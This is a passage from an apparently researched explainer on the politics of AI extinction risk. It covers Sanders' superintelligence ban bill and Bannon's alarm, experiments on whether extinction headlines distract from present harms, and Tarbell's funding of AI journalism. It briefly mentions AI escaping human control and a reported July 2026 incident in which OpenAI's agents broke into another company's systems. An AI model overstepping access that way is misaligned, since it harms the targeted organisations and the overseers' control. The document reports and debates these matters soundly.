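The account of shared origins is partly right. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in transhumanist discussion groups in the 1990s. Lovely reports that in 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get early funding and with a "critical" role in the decision to start OpenAI.

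But people with a shared past can want opposite things. Lovely's story opens with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and Sutton told Lovely that understanding "can go on without meat humans". When Lovely asked Bengio about their views, he said that trying to build AI that could overpower people should be a crime. A single label for all of these people hides this disagreement, which is the one that matters most to everyone else. Even a close link to eugenics would not settle whether an advanced machine would be safe.

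Some of the hostility comes from how the two camps have treated each other. Google forced Gebru out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising language models. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, but Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked there, did not. When CNN later asked him why, he said her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Raji complained to Lovely that the safety side has far more money and power. Lovely found an estimate that funding for AI safety start-ups and nonprofits quadrupled in two years, to $144 million in 2022, but he found no comparable figure for the ethics camp.

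### "Spicy autocomplete"

Robinson took the danger seriously. He said that if everyone's computer held the equivalent of a thousand scientists, one malicious person might be able to design a plague. He and Lovely spent much of the conversation on bioweapons, killer robots and war. These dangers are easier to believe in than Yudkowsky's story of a machine with its own plans, so a reader who rejected that story could still finish the interview worried.

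Lovely kept writing for Jacobin. In 2024 he blamed pressure from the technology industry for Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. A later article, "The Bosses' Oldest Dream", argues that designers of the first computers had labour discipline in mind and that young office workers are now suffering as a result. In 2024 he had complained that socialists wrote about little except discrimination and jobs, but he has since written a good deal about jobs himself.

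Other left-wing magazines mostly rejected the premise that AI is, or soon will be, intelligent. Dan Kagan-Kans collected examples in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in early 2026. The Nation had printed the view that AI knows things only in the way a calculator "knows that 2 plus 3 is 5". The New Republic, the New York Review of Books and n+1 had published similar dismissals, and the novelist Cory Doctorow called the technology a "spicy autocomplete machine". The extinction argument depends on AI being able to outwit people, so it fails if these critics are right.

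Kagan-Kans answers that predicting words well across so much text may require some internal picture of the world. Describing AI as autocomplete also leaves out that developers now train it to work through problems step by step. Progress in AI has supported his view. In autumn 2025 n+1 forecast that progress would stall, but within a year AI was solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

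His evidence about the left is thinner. He relied on a handful of quotations from four magazines, not including Jacobin, and did not count their articles. In a rebuttal, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, another writer described Transformer as an "effective altruist AI newsletter", which encourages readers to judge the complaint by its origin. Catherine Bracy, a progressive, was more sympathetic. In *The Critics are Right*, she found some of the rebuttals persuasive but agreed that the left risked losing the politics of AI to the populist right.

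### Bernie Sanders

Kagan-Kans thought that left-wing politicians were taking AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals were, and named Senator Bernie Sanders as the most famous example. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an opinion piece for the Guardian that his Senate office also published, Sanders asked whether AI was an existential threat to human control of the planet. He also asked, among other questions, what data centres would do to the environment and whether robot soldiers would make leaders more willing to go to war.

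Extinction became more prominent in his speeches and bills during 2026. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building AI data centres until safeguards existed, and PC Gamer reported that he included human survival among the things at stake. That spring he hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and two Chinese experts. One of them, Zeng Yi, said nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, according to the transcript in Pekingnology, a newsletter about China.

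Some of Sanders's usual allies were dismayed. The linguist Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author on the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, has a podcast with the sociologist Alex Hanna. In their May 2026 episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, they presented the panel as the latest stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the bill with Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison.

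The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system able to plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This nearly matches the wording of Grace's question about extinction or "disempowerment of the human species", which AI researchers had been answering since 2022. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Republicans controlled Congress that September and it had little chance of passing.

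Sanders's language is closer to Lovely's than to Yudkowsky's. In the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said that the future of humanity could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". But he had blamed billionaires for decades and may never have read Lovely's Jacobin story. An easier link to trace is Cotra, whom Lovely had quoted on the inefficiency of humans and who was due to brief senators for Sanders on 16 September alongside Hinton and Tegmark.

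Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, previewed that briefing and repeated Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction without quoting a sceptic. It also reported the warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, and one from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, who said developers were continuing partly because of "commercial incentives". Its readers could get both the extinction argument and Lovely's explanation for it from people inside an AI company.

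Sanders bases part of his case on the word of executives he otherwise distrusts, repeatedly citing their admission that they may lose control of their technology. People who think talk of doom is advertising will think he has fallen for it. Sanders can reply that he also relies on Hinton, who has left the industry, and on things that have already happened, such as the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

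His economic plans are harder to reconcile with a ban. In June he proposed a tax that the largest AI companies would pay in shares. The LPE Project, a blog about law and political economy, reports that the tax would give the public a 50% stake in those companies, worth about $7 trillion. The government could use its shareholder votes to make the companies more careful, but it would also lose a great deal of money if a pause on advanced AI made the shares fall.

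In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders admitted he was no expert and that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Similar reasoning about small chances of enormous losses led some effective altruists to AI. Chalmers had likewise told Lovely for the cover story that even a 5% chance of human-level AI was worth worrying about.

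### The same fear on the right

The argument also reached conservative media. In March 2023, ten months before Jacobin's cover story, a Fox News reporter asked the White House about Yudkowsky's prediction.

The argument's loudest advocate on the populist right is Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*. By June 2025 he was telling listeners that AI would bring the most radical change in human history and "must be stopped". Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reports that he accused the people building AI of wanting money, power and eternal life because they did not believe in the "Judeo-Christian West". Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* describes him as the voice of religious conservatives in a fight with secular technology enthusiasts over Trump's movement.

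In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), a long article in a conservative magazine, Bannon called AI "the central issue of our time" and said its makers were summoning a demon. The writer observed that the Vatican and Silicon Valley's "polyamorous" rationalists shared Bannon's alarm, and suspected talk of demons would make Yudkowsky uncomfortable.

Safety campaigners welcomed allies from both left and right. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck were "fighting for the same thing". According to the newspaper, donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. A populist revolt against AI companies now gave the campaigners another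 way to win support.

Sanders and Bannon both spoke at a conference in Washington on 15 September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identifies it as the Pro-Human Assembly. Shepard and Birnbaum's *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (2026) reports that each warned of potentially catastrophic risks and of the power of AI companies. Javaid and Huo judged their policies far apart in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

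Sanders and Bannon both fear AI, but they disagree about how to respond, most of all over China. Sanders wants a treaty and cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. Bannon told NPR, in *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), that he would cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese citizens who work for American AI companies. The United States could then take its time over regulation without halting its own development. His plan is a harsher version of the policy that Jacobin, in 2023, accused longtermists of promoting.

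The right as a whole has not followed Bannon either. Trump rejects a slowdown and said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "smart president". In June, The American Spectator's *AI* (2026) mocked hatred of the technology as a left-wing habit and an excuse for the left's own failures.

Bannon does not trust the people who first raised the alarm either. He calls the technology billionaires "transhumanist" and accuses them of wanting to replace ordinary humans with an improved version. Gebru and Torres had reached a similar view of Silicon Valley from the opposite end of politics. Bannon also distrusts the AI companies that now ask Washington for rules. He told NPR that such rules could give the largest companies a "moat" against competitors.

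## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from harms happening now?

Many in the AI ethics camp think warnings about extinction are themselves harmful because they draw attention away from what AI is already doing to people. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, suspects the distraction is deliberate. In his Jacobin story, Lovely quotes her calling such warnings "really a play to take all the air out of the room", meant to prevent "meaningful movement in the present moment".

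Deborah Raji suggested to Lovely that technology giants who know they must be "the bad guy in some dimension" would prefer the danger to be "abstract and long-term in timeline". This is a milder accusation than Myers West's claim of a strategy, because companies could have that preference without inventing or spreading the fear.

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms was common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Myers West and Kak objected in the Atlantic article *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* that discussions of AI were often far removed from how people use it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords later said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract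 policymakers, though the Lords did not rule out a catastrophe.

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction may mean that the public stops caring about biased software, that lawmakers write rules for machines that do not exist yet, or that donors pay for the wrong research. Any of these could be true without the others, and researchers have tested some much more than others.

### Is the warning an advertisement?

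In 2023, critics suspected that talk of extinction advertised AI companies' products and would win the companies favourable rules. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* adds that such talk helps them recruit, because talented people want to work on something so important. Academics who sincerely fear extinction could therefore help the companies without meaning to.

Lovely answered the claim that extinction warnings are advertising for the AI industry by saying that few technology giants signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Ajeya Cotra argued that the belief that AI could end humanity is hostile to the industry. Her argument gained some support when Bernie Sanders later used executives' own warnings to argue for a ban on superintelligence.

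Sam Altman's public statements also fit the advertising theory badly. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May, under oath, he answered a similar question from senators without mentioning extinction. By November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." If he had been talking about extinction to sell his products, he had little reason to stop just as OpenAI was, according to Lovely, getting closer to profitability.

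Raji's explanation fits better. Days before OpenAI's board dismissed him, Altman said that current models were fine and would not need heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had lobbied to keep models like ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI law. Both companies could benefit from a debate about machines they had not built yet without promoting fear of extinction themselves.

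Companies can also use the distraction argument for their own purposes. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at Baidu, have accused the industry of promoting fear of extinction. If the public agreed with them, companies building advanced AI would probably face fewer rules. Both sides hold views that suit somebody's business, so a commercial benefit does not show who is right.

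### Can people worry about both?

AI safety advocates usually answer that AI can both cause harm now and end the world later. Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed the extinction statement, has worked on measuring and reducing bias in AI and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference. Safety advocates also often ask whether work on long-term climate change distracts from oil spills and air pollution.

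*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the stronger claim that the harm AI does now can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country flooded with false information might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. If so, people who want to prevent extinction also have a reason to work on present harms.

These replies show that the two worries are compatible, but the critics are complaining about time and money, which are limited. Some in the safety camp admit that the critics have a point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that some people working on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" AI's immediate problems. Experiments can help to show whether their warnings make other people do the same.

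### What readers of the headlines thought

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a study of 10,800 people by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

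One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate problems, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

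Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits on whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, the group that read those headlines should have rated immediate harms lower.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
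|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
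| The same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At that threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if all 69 were false, so the researchers adjusted their P values upwards.

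The headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also went up, though only one increase was significant after the adjustment. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

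In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, as the critics would predict. The adjusted P value just missed significance. The effect did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The earlier result was probably a fluke, although a small effect remains possible.

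Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend the safety camp. When she announced the results, she called its worry "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from that camp, observes that any bias she had ran against the finding. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

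Her caution is justified, because participants saw five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from months of coverage. They could also rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank the dangers in the first two studies, which would force a choice, but their main results cover only the separate ratings. The third study repeated parts of the first two, but no independent team seems to have replicated the experiments.

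Some campaigners worry instead that talk of extinction does not hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, say that messages about extinction have not produced "sustained mobilization". If they are right, these messages have probably not drawn many people away from other causes.

The experiments therefore weaken the claim that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms, but they provide much less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, still calls the wider question contested. It contrasts the Zurich result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

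### What lawmakers write about

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 shows how talk of extinction might distract lawmakers. It required companies to share the results of safety tests, but only for models probably larger than any they had trained so far. Myers West called such size thresholds a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung, head of policy at GovAI, a think tank in the safety camp, told Lovely that he wanted some rules for the most capable models already in use, but thought it "a lot more politically viable" to regulate systems that nobody had built yet. A government that regulates only future systems could appear to act on AI without requiring any company to change anything.

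But the same order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later is a better example for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one was about harm to society such as bias. The organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were already handling such problems. The declaration that 28 countries signed there recognised existing harms as well as the danger of losing control.

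Either side can pick single events that suit its case, so it helps to count documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 laws, bills, orders and other federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model rated how fully each document covered 24 kinds of risk. The documents gave the most attention to security flaws, unreliable systems and failures of governance, and little to environmental harm and the devaluation of human work, which both matter to the ethics camp.

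In MIT's broader analysis of about 1,000 documents from the same collection, privacy and transparency were among the five most covered risks, and concentration of power was among the five least covered. According to the analysis, the AI model tends to overstate coverage in documents with a lot of governance language, so the ranking is only approximate.

So federal documents do neglect some of the subjects the critics raise. But the subjects that get the most attention are mostly practical problems with systems already in use, such as hacking and unreliability. Extinction does not seem to have displaced the neglected ones.

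State governments paid even less attention to runaway AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 18 reports published by AI committees in American states. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports, and false or misleading information in 44%. None of them mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research literature used for comparison. Nearly all the reports date from 2023 or later, when the extinction argument was already in the news.

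The committees gave most risks less space than benefits. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups. Promises about AI may therefore have drawn more attention away from present harms than predictions of doom did.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about the United States Senate from six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Senators and witnesses kept returning to the ideas that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that America had to stay ahead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but dismissed a pause because, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen".

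Leach believes the hearings neglected present harms, and she strongly criticizes the industry's influence. She blames the neglect on promises such as curing cancer, not on talk of extinction. But her study is a close reading of what people said, and she did not set out to test the distraction argument. Two of the six hearings were also about present problems, namely the future of journalism and faked election material.

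None of these studies can show what lawmakers would have written without the warnings about extinction. Hung and colleagues pool documents from before and after spring 2023, but a researcher could separate them by year to check whether attention to discrimination or privacy fell once the warnings became famous. For now, the evidence suggests that the warnings are unlikely to have distracted American lawmakers much, especially in the states, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

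### Where the money goes

The claim about research money is the least tested. Lovely found no total for the ethics camp to compare with the safety camp's $144 million for 2022. Even with both totals, the critics would need to show that donors to safety work would otherwise have paid for research on present harms. If Coefficient Giving had not been interested in AI risk, it might have spent the money on more malaria nets rather than research on biased software.

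The ethics camp could still raise money after the extinction statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to expose bias in AI, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. That November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public, such as threats to democracy and workers' rights. These sums make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but the camp might have received more if it had not been competing with talk of extinction.

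Technology companies, by contrast, cut their AI ethics teams. Lovely doubts that they spent the money on extinction risk instead. Google DeepMind's ethics board, whose members included the effective altruist philosopher Toby Ord, met only once, in 2015. A Google researcher told Lovely that colleagues "don't talk about long-term risk" in the office.

Both camps also have far less money than the industry. Lovely cites an estimate of roughly $94 million for AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023, about two-thirds of what AI safety groups received in all of 2022. Nobody appears to have studied whether the two camps take money from each other, which would require following individual funders over time to see whether those that began paying for work on extinction gave less to work on discrimination or surveillance.

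## Who pays for reporting on AI?

Money for AI journalism is easier to trace than money for AI research. Much of it passes through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to work at TIME, NBC News, Bloomberg, the Guardian, The Verge and other news organisations. The center also funded Jakub Kraus's fellowship at Lawfare.

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a charity incubator. He had previously co-founded Training for Good, an effective altruism training organisation where the Tarbell fellowship began. The Tarbell Center introduced its senior staff on a 2025 fundraising page. Leah Harrison, who manages partnerships, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg. Sawyer Bernath, who manages operations, used to run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics.

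Tarbell told those donors that advanced AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years and could bring mass unemployment, AI-enabled bioterrorism or systems that escape human control. It expected newsrooms to miss important stories about this, because most lack the money for long investigations and few journalists have studied the evidence for such risks. Tarbell wants newsrooms to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change, and aims to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

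### How the fellowship works

Tarbell's best-known programme is its 12-month fellowship. According to the advert for the 2026 round, Journo Resources' *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship, Tarbell Center*, Tarbell is looking for people who write clearly, are persistent and deeply interested in AI, and are willing to follow a story that conflicts with their prior beliefs. Newsroom experience is desirable but not necessary. Many fellows come from technology journalism, machine learning research or AI governance.

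The advert mentions fears that AI could help terrorists start pandemics, but it doesn't mention extinction. Tarbell also recruited on the effective altruists' forum, where *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* sought people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". It said journalists could hold AI companies accountable and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

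Fellows first take a ten-week, full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. They then spend a week together in the San Francisco Bay Area, with speakers and workshops. After that, they work for nine months as reporters in a newsroom. Tarbell pays them $60,000 to $80,000, depending on where they live. Senior fellows, who have at least five years' experience in journalism or AI, get $90,000 to $110,000 and help mentor the others during the course.

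The terms were more modest in the 2024 round. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* describes a stipend of $35,000 to $50,000 and a course of about ten hours a week for eight weeks.

The programme has also grown, from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell announced 21 more in September 2026, bringing the number at work to 24, according to Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?* That article, an opinion piece about coverage of the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is hostile to Tarbell. At the advertised rates, stipends for 24 people would cost between $1.4 million and $2.6 million.

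Tarbell's list of past placements includes Harry Booth at TIME, Aisha Down at the Guardian, Nilesh Christopher at the Los Angeles Times and Vincent Chow at the South China Morning Post. By late 2026, Tarbell also had fellows at USA Today and The Dispatch.

A newsroom gets a reporter without having to pay the salary, which matters in an industry that is cutting jobs. NBC News took on its fellow in September 2025, a month before it announced major layoffs. Tarbell reported that year that 42% of those who had finished a full-time fellowship had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others freelanced, left journalism, or stayed at the same newsroom for another year, paid by Tarbell.

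### Grants, residencies and a newsletter

Tarbell also pays for individual stories. The terms of its summer 2026 round appear in Roush (2026), *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*. Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world could apply for $1,000 to $20,000 to cover any reporting cost, including their own time. The round had six subjects:

- the conduct of leading AI companies
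- AI policy and politics
- explanation and analysis
- the use of AI by governments and armed forces
- AI's effects on work
- AI in China

A story about human extinction could fit under several of these headings, but none requires one. Earlier grants paid for an investigation of the weapons company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, a series on AI's energy use in MIT Technology Review, and an article in Le Monde on how to test whether AI models are safe.

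Senior writers can apply for residencies, which give them time for longer projects. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at the New York Times, spent six months studying AI and then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, used his residency in 2024 to develop Transformer, which he now edits and which became Tarbell's own publication.

Transformer publishes news and analysis for people who make decisions about AI in government and industry. It had just over 6,000 subscribers in 2025, when Tarbell was raising money to increase that to 40,000. It also published Dan Kagan-Kans's complaint that the left was ignoring AI. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), another article critical of Tarbell, quotes Transformer's ethics page as saying that it is "primarily funded by Coefficient Giving".

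Transformer covers the safety camp, which is also its main source of money. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. The group had passed at least $5.5 million to political committees without naming the donors.

### Who funds Tarbell?

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, is the fullest public account of Tarbell's income. It lists $25,993,457 from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million, or 89%. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million through his Survival and Flourishing Fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave $593,334 and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000. The other seven funders, all private individuals or couples, gave about $39,000 between them.

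The total is slightly too high because it includes $28,650 that Tarbell has given back. Tarbell had raised the money on Manifund, a fundraising site that also owns the database. In September 2026 Tarbell returned all of it to protest Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who had run Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

A bigger problem is that Manifund's database leaves out some donors. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names several of them, including ACX Grants and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. According to Amuse on X, Tarbell lists Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises wealthy donors, among those who have given $1 million or more. If the database omits that gift, Tarbell's real income is at least $27 million and Coefficient's share is at most about 86%.

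*Training for Good* (2023), a page from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, confirms the earliest of Coefficient's grants. It records $999,000 for the fellowship and for Training for Good's general costs, so some of the money may have paid for other work. Open Philanthropy had originally published the same grant as $575,000. It classed the grant as helping to build a community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks, so the foundation was paying for journalism as part of its work on those risks.

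Amuse on X divides the rest of Coefficient's total into about $5.3 million across 2024 and 2025 and $16.8 million in February 2026. The writer took these figures from Manifund's database, so although they and the $999,000 from 2023 match Manifund's total to the dollar, the match doesn't independently confirm the amounts. The February grant is nearly two-thirds of Tarbell's recorded income and is the figure that most needs confirmation from the funder.

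Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave away more than $600 million in their 2025 financial year, and that global health has received the largest share of their giving. Even the February grant would be less than 3% of a year's giving at that level.

In a November 2025 review that Manifund reprints, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator in the movement's circle, judged Tarbell to be in "a solid place". He doubted whether aspiring AI reporters needed fellowships, since there was already so much technology reporting, but said he would still be happy to see Tarbell get more funding.

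Tarbell does not accept donations from the leading AI companies, according to Amuse on X, but its two largest donors have both invested in one of them, Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first major funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. By late 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna's stake was worth an estimated $500 million. Tuna told Forbes India that they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year to direct any large return to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

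### Why do press reports give smaller sums?

Tarbell lists its donors in bands by how much they gave, and the highest band is $1 million or more. A reporter who relies on the bands can tell that Coefficient gave at least $1 million, but not that it gave $23 million. The Washington Examiner used the bands to report that the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn's fund had each given between $100,000 and $1 million.

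Coefficient had given about $6.3 million before February 2026, so nobody writing in 2025 could have found the present total. Grants can also be listed under different names. A search for "Tarbell" might miss the 2023 grant, which went to Training for Good, and Tallinn's gifts may appear under his name or his fund's.

The smallest figure differs from the others because it counts money going out. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that Tarbell had committed about $400,000 over four years, including through its programmes for early-career journalists. This cannot include the fellowships, because sixteen stipends in 2025 would have cost $560,000 even at the lowest rate from the year before. The $400,000 is probably the total for individual reporting projects.

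### The $10 million pledge

In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund whole newsrooms. Tani (2026) broke the news in Semafor with *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, which described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". Tarbell promised to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027 to new reporting teams at existing outlets and new publications and series. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few projects could receive millions.

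A year earlier, Tarbell had planned a $500,000 pilot for such grants. It received the $16.8 million from Coefficient between the two announcements, which probably made the twentyfold increase possible.

The first two grants are connected with NPR, the American public radio network. NPR's Power and Influence team gets $250,000 to expand its coverage of how AI affects politics, money and power. *Machine Gods*, a show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, gets $480,000, somewhat more than the Rockefeller Foundation paid to start Future Perfect. Roose and Newton used to host *Hard Fork*, the podcast on which Lina Khan gave her p(doom).

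In September, NPR (2026) announced *Machine Gods*, a free video show with two episodes a week and a radio version to follow in early 2027. Roose said in the announcement that most coverage of AI was "either cheerleading or doomsaying" and that he wanted to make something for people who wanted to know what was actually happening. NPR called the show an acquisition but also described it as part of the hosts' independent venture, so it is unclear how much of the $480,000 goes to NPR.

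Roose told Semafor that Newton had already worked with Tarbell through his technology newsletter, Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions. Newton also sits on the panel that judges Tarbell's grants for individual stories, according to Amuse on X.

Roush (2026), *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, lists the subjects Tarbell wants to fund. They are mostly the same as those for individual stories, plus lobbying and campaign finance, AI's potential to transform society, and incidents involving AI. Tarbell had told donors in 2025 that incidents mattered because reporters who understand AI could recognise "warning shots", early signs of a serious danger, and explain them to decision-makers with suitable urgency.

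Tarbell leaves editorial decisions to the newsrooms. Crosson described two firewalls to Semafor, one between the donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell also asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. More than $9 million of the pledge has no announced recipient yet. Applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026.

### Other money for newsrooms

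Coefficient has also paid for journalism directly. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave $110,000 to the reporter Mordechai Rorvig for independent work on computer science, AI and AI safety. In June 2025 it gave $1 million to The Argument, the magazine Kelsey Piper later joined, for journalism about economic growth and related policies, although the magazine also covers AI.

Foundations closer to the AI ethics camp have their own fund, Humanity AI. Its ten founding partners include the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations and Omidyar Network, which separately supports residencies for reporters. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations and another $10 million to be awarded later through an open call. The AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute each received $500,000.

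The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting, received the same amount to help journalists around the world cover AI. It is the only one of the 12 recipients whose grant is specifically for journalism, and it received about 6% of the $8 million.

AI companies give newsrooms large sums too, but mainly to use AI, not to report on it. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it and Microsoft would provide up to $10 million through the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit in Philadelphia that supports local news. Half was cash and half was credit for the two companies' products. The first five news organisations each received money to hire an AI specialist for two years. The Philadelphia Inquirer planned to build a conversational search tool for its archives, and The Seattle Times to use AI first in advertising sales.

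Five more joined later, including ProPublica, which wanted an engineer to explore how language models could sort tips from readers and send them to the right journalist. In September 2026 OpenAI alone added another $10 million, again half in cash and half in credits, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. That brought OpenAI's contribution to $15 million, compared with Microsoft's $5 million.

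| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
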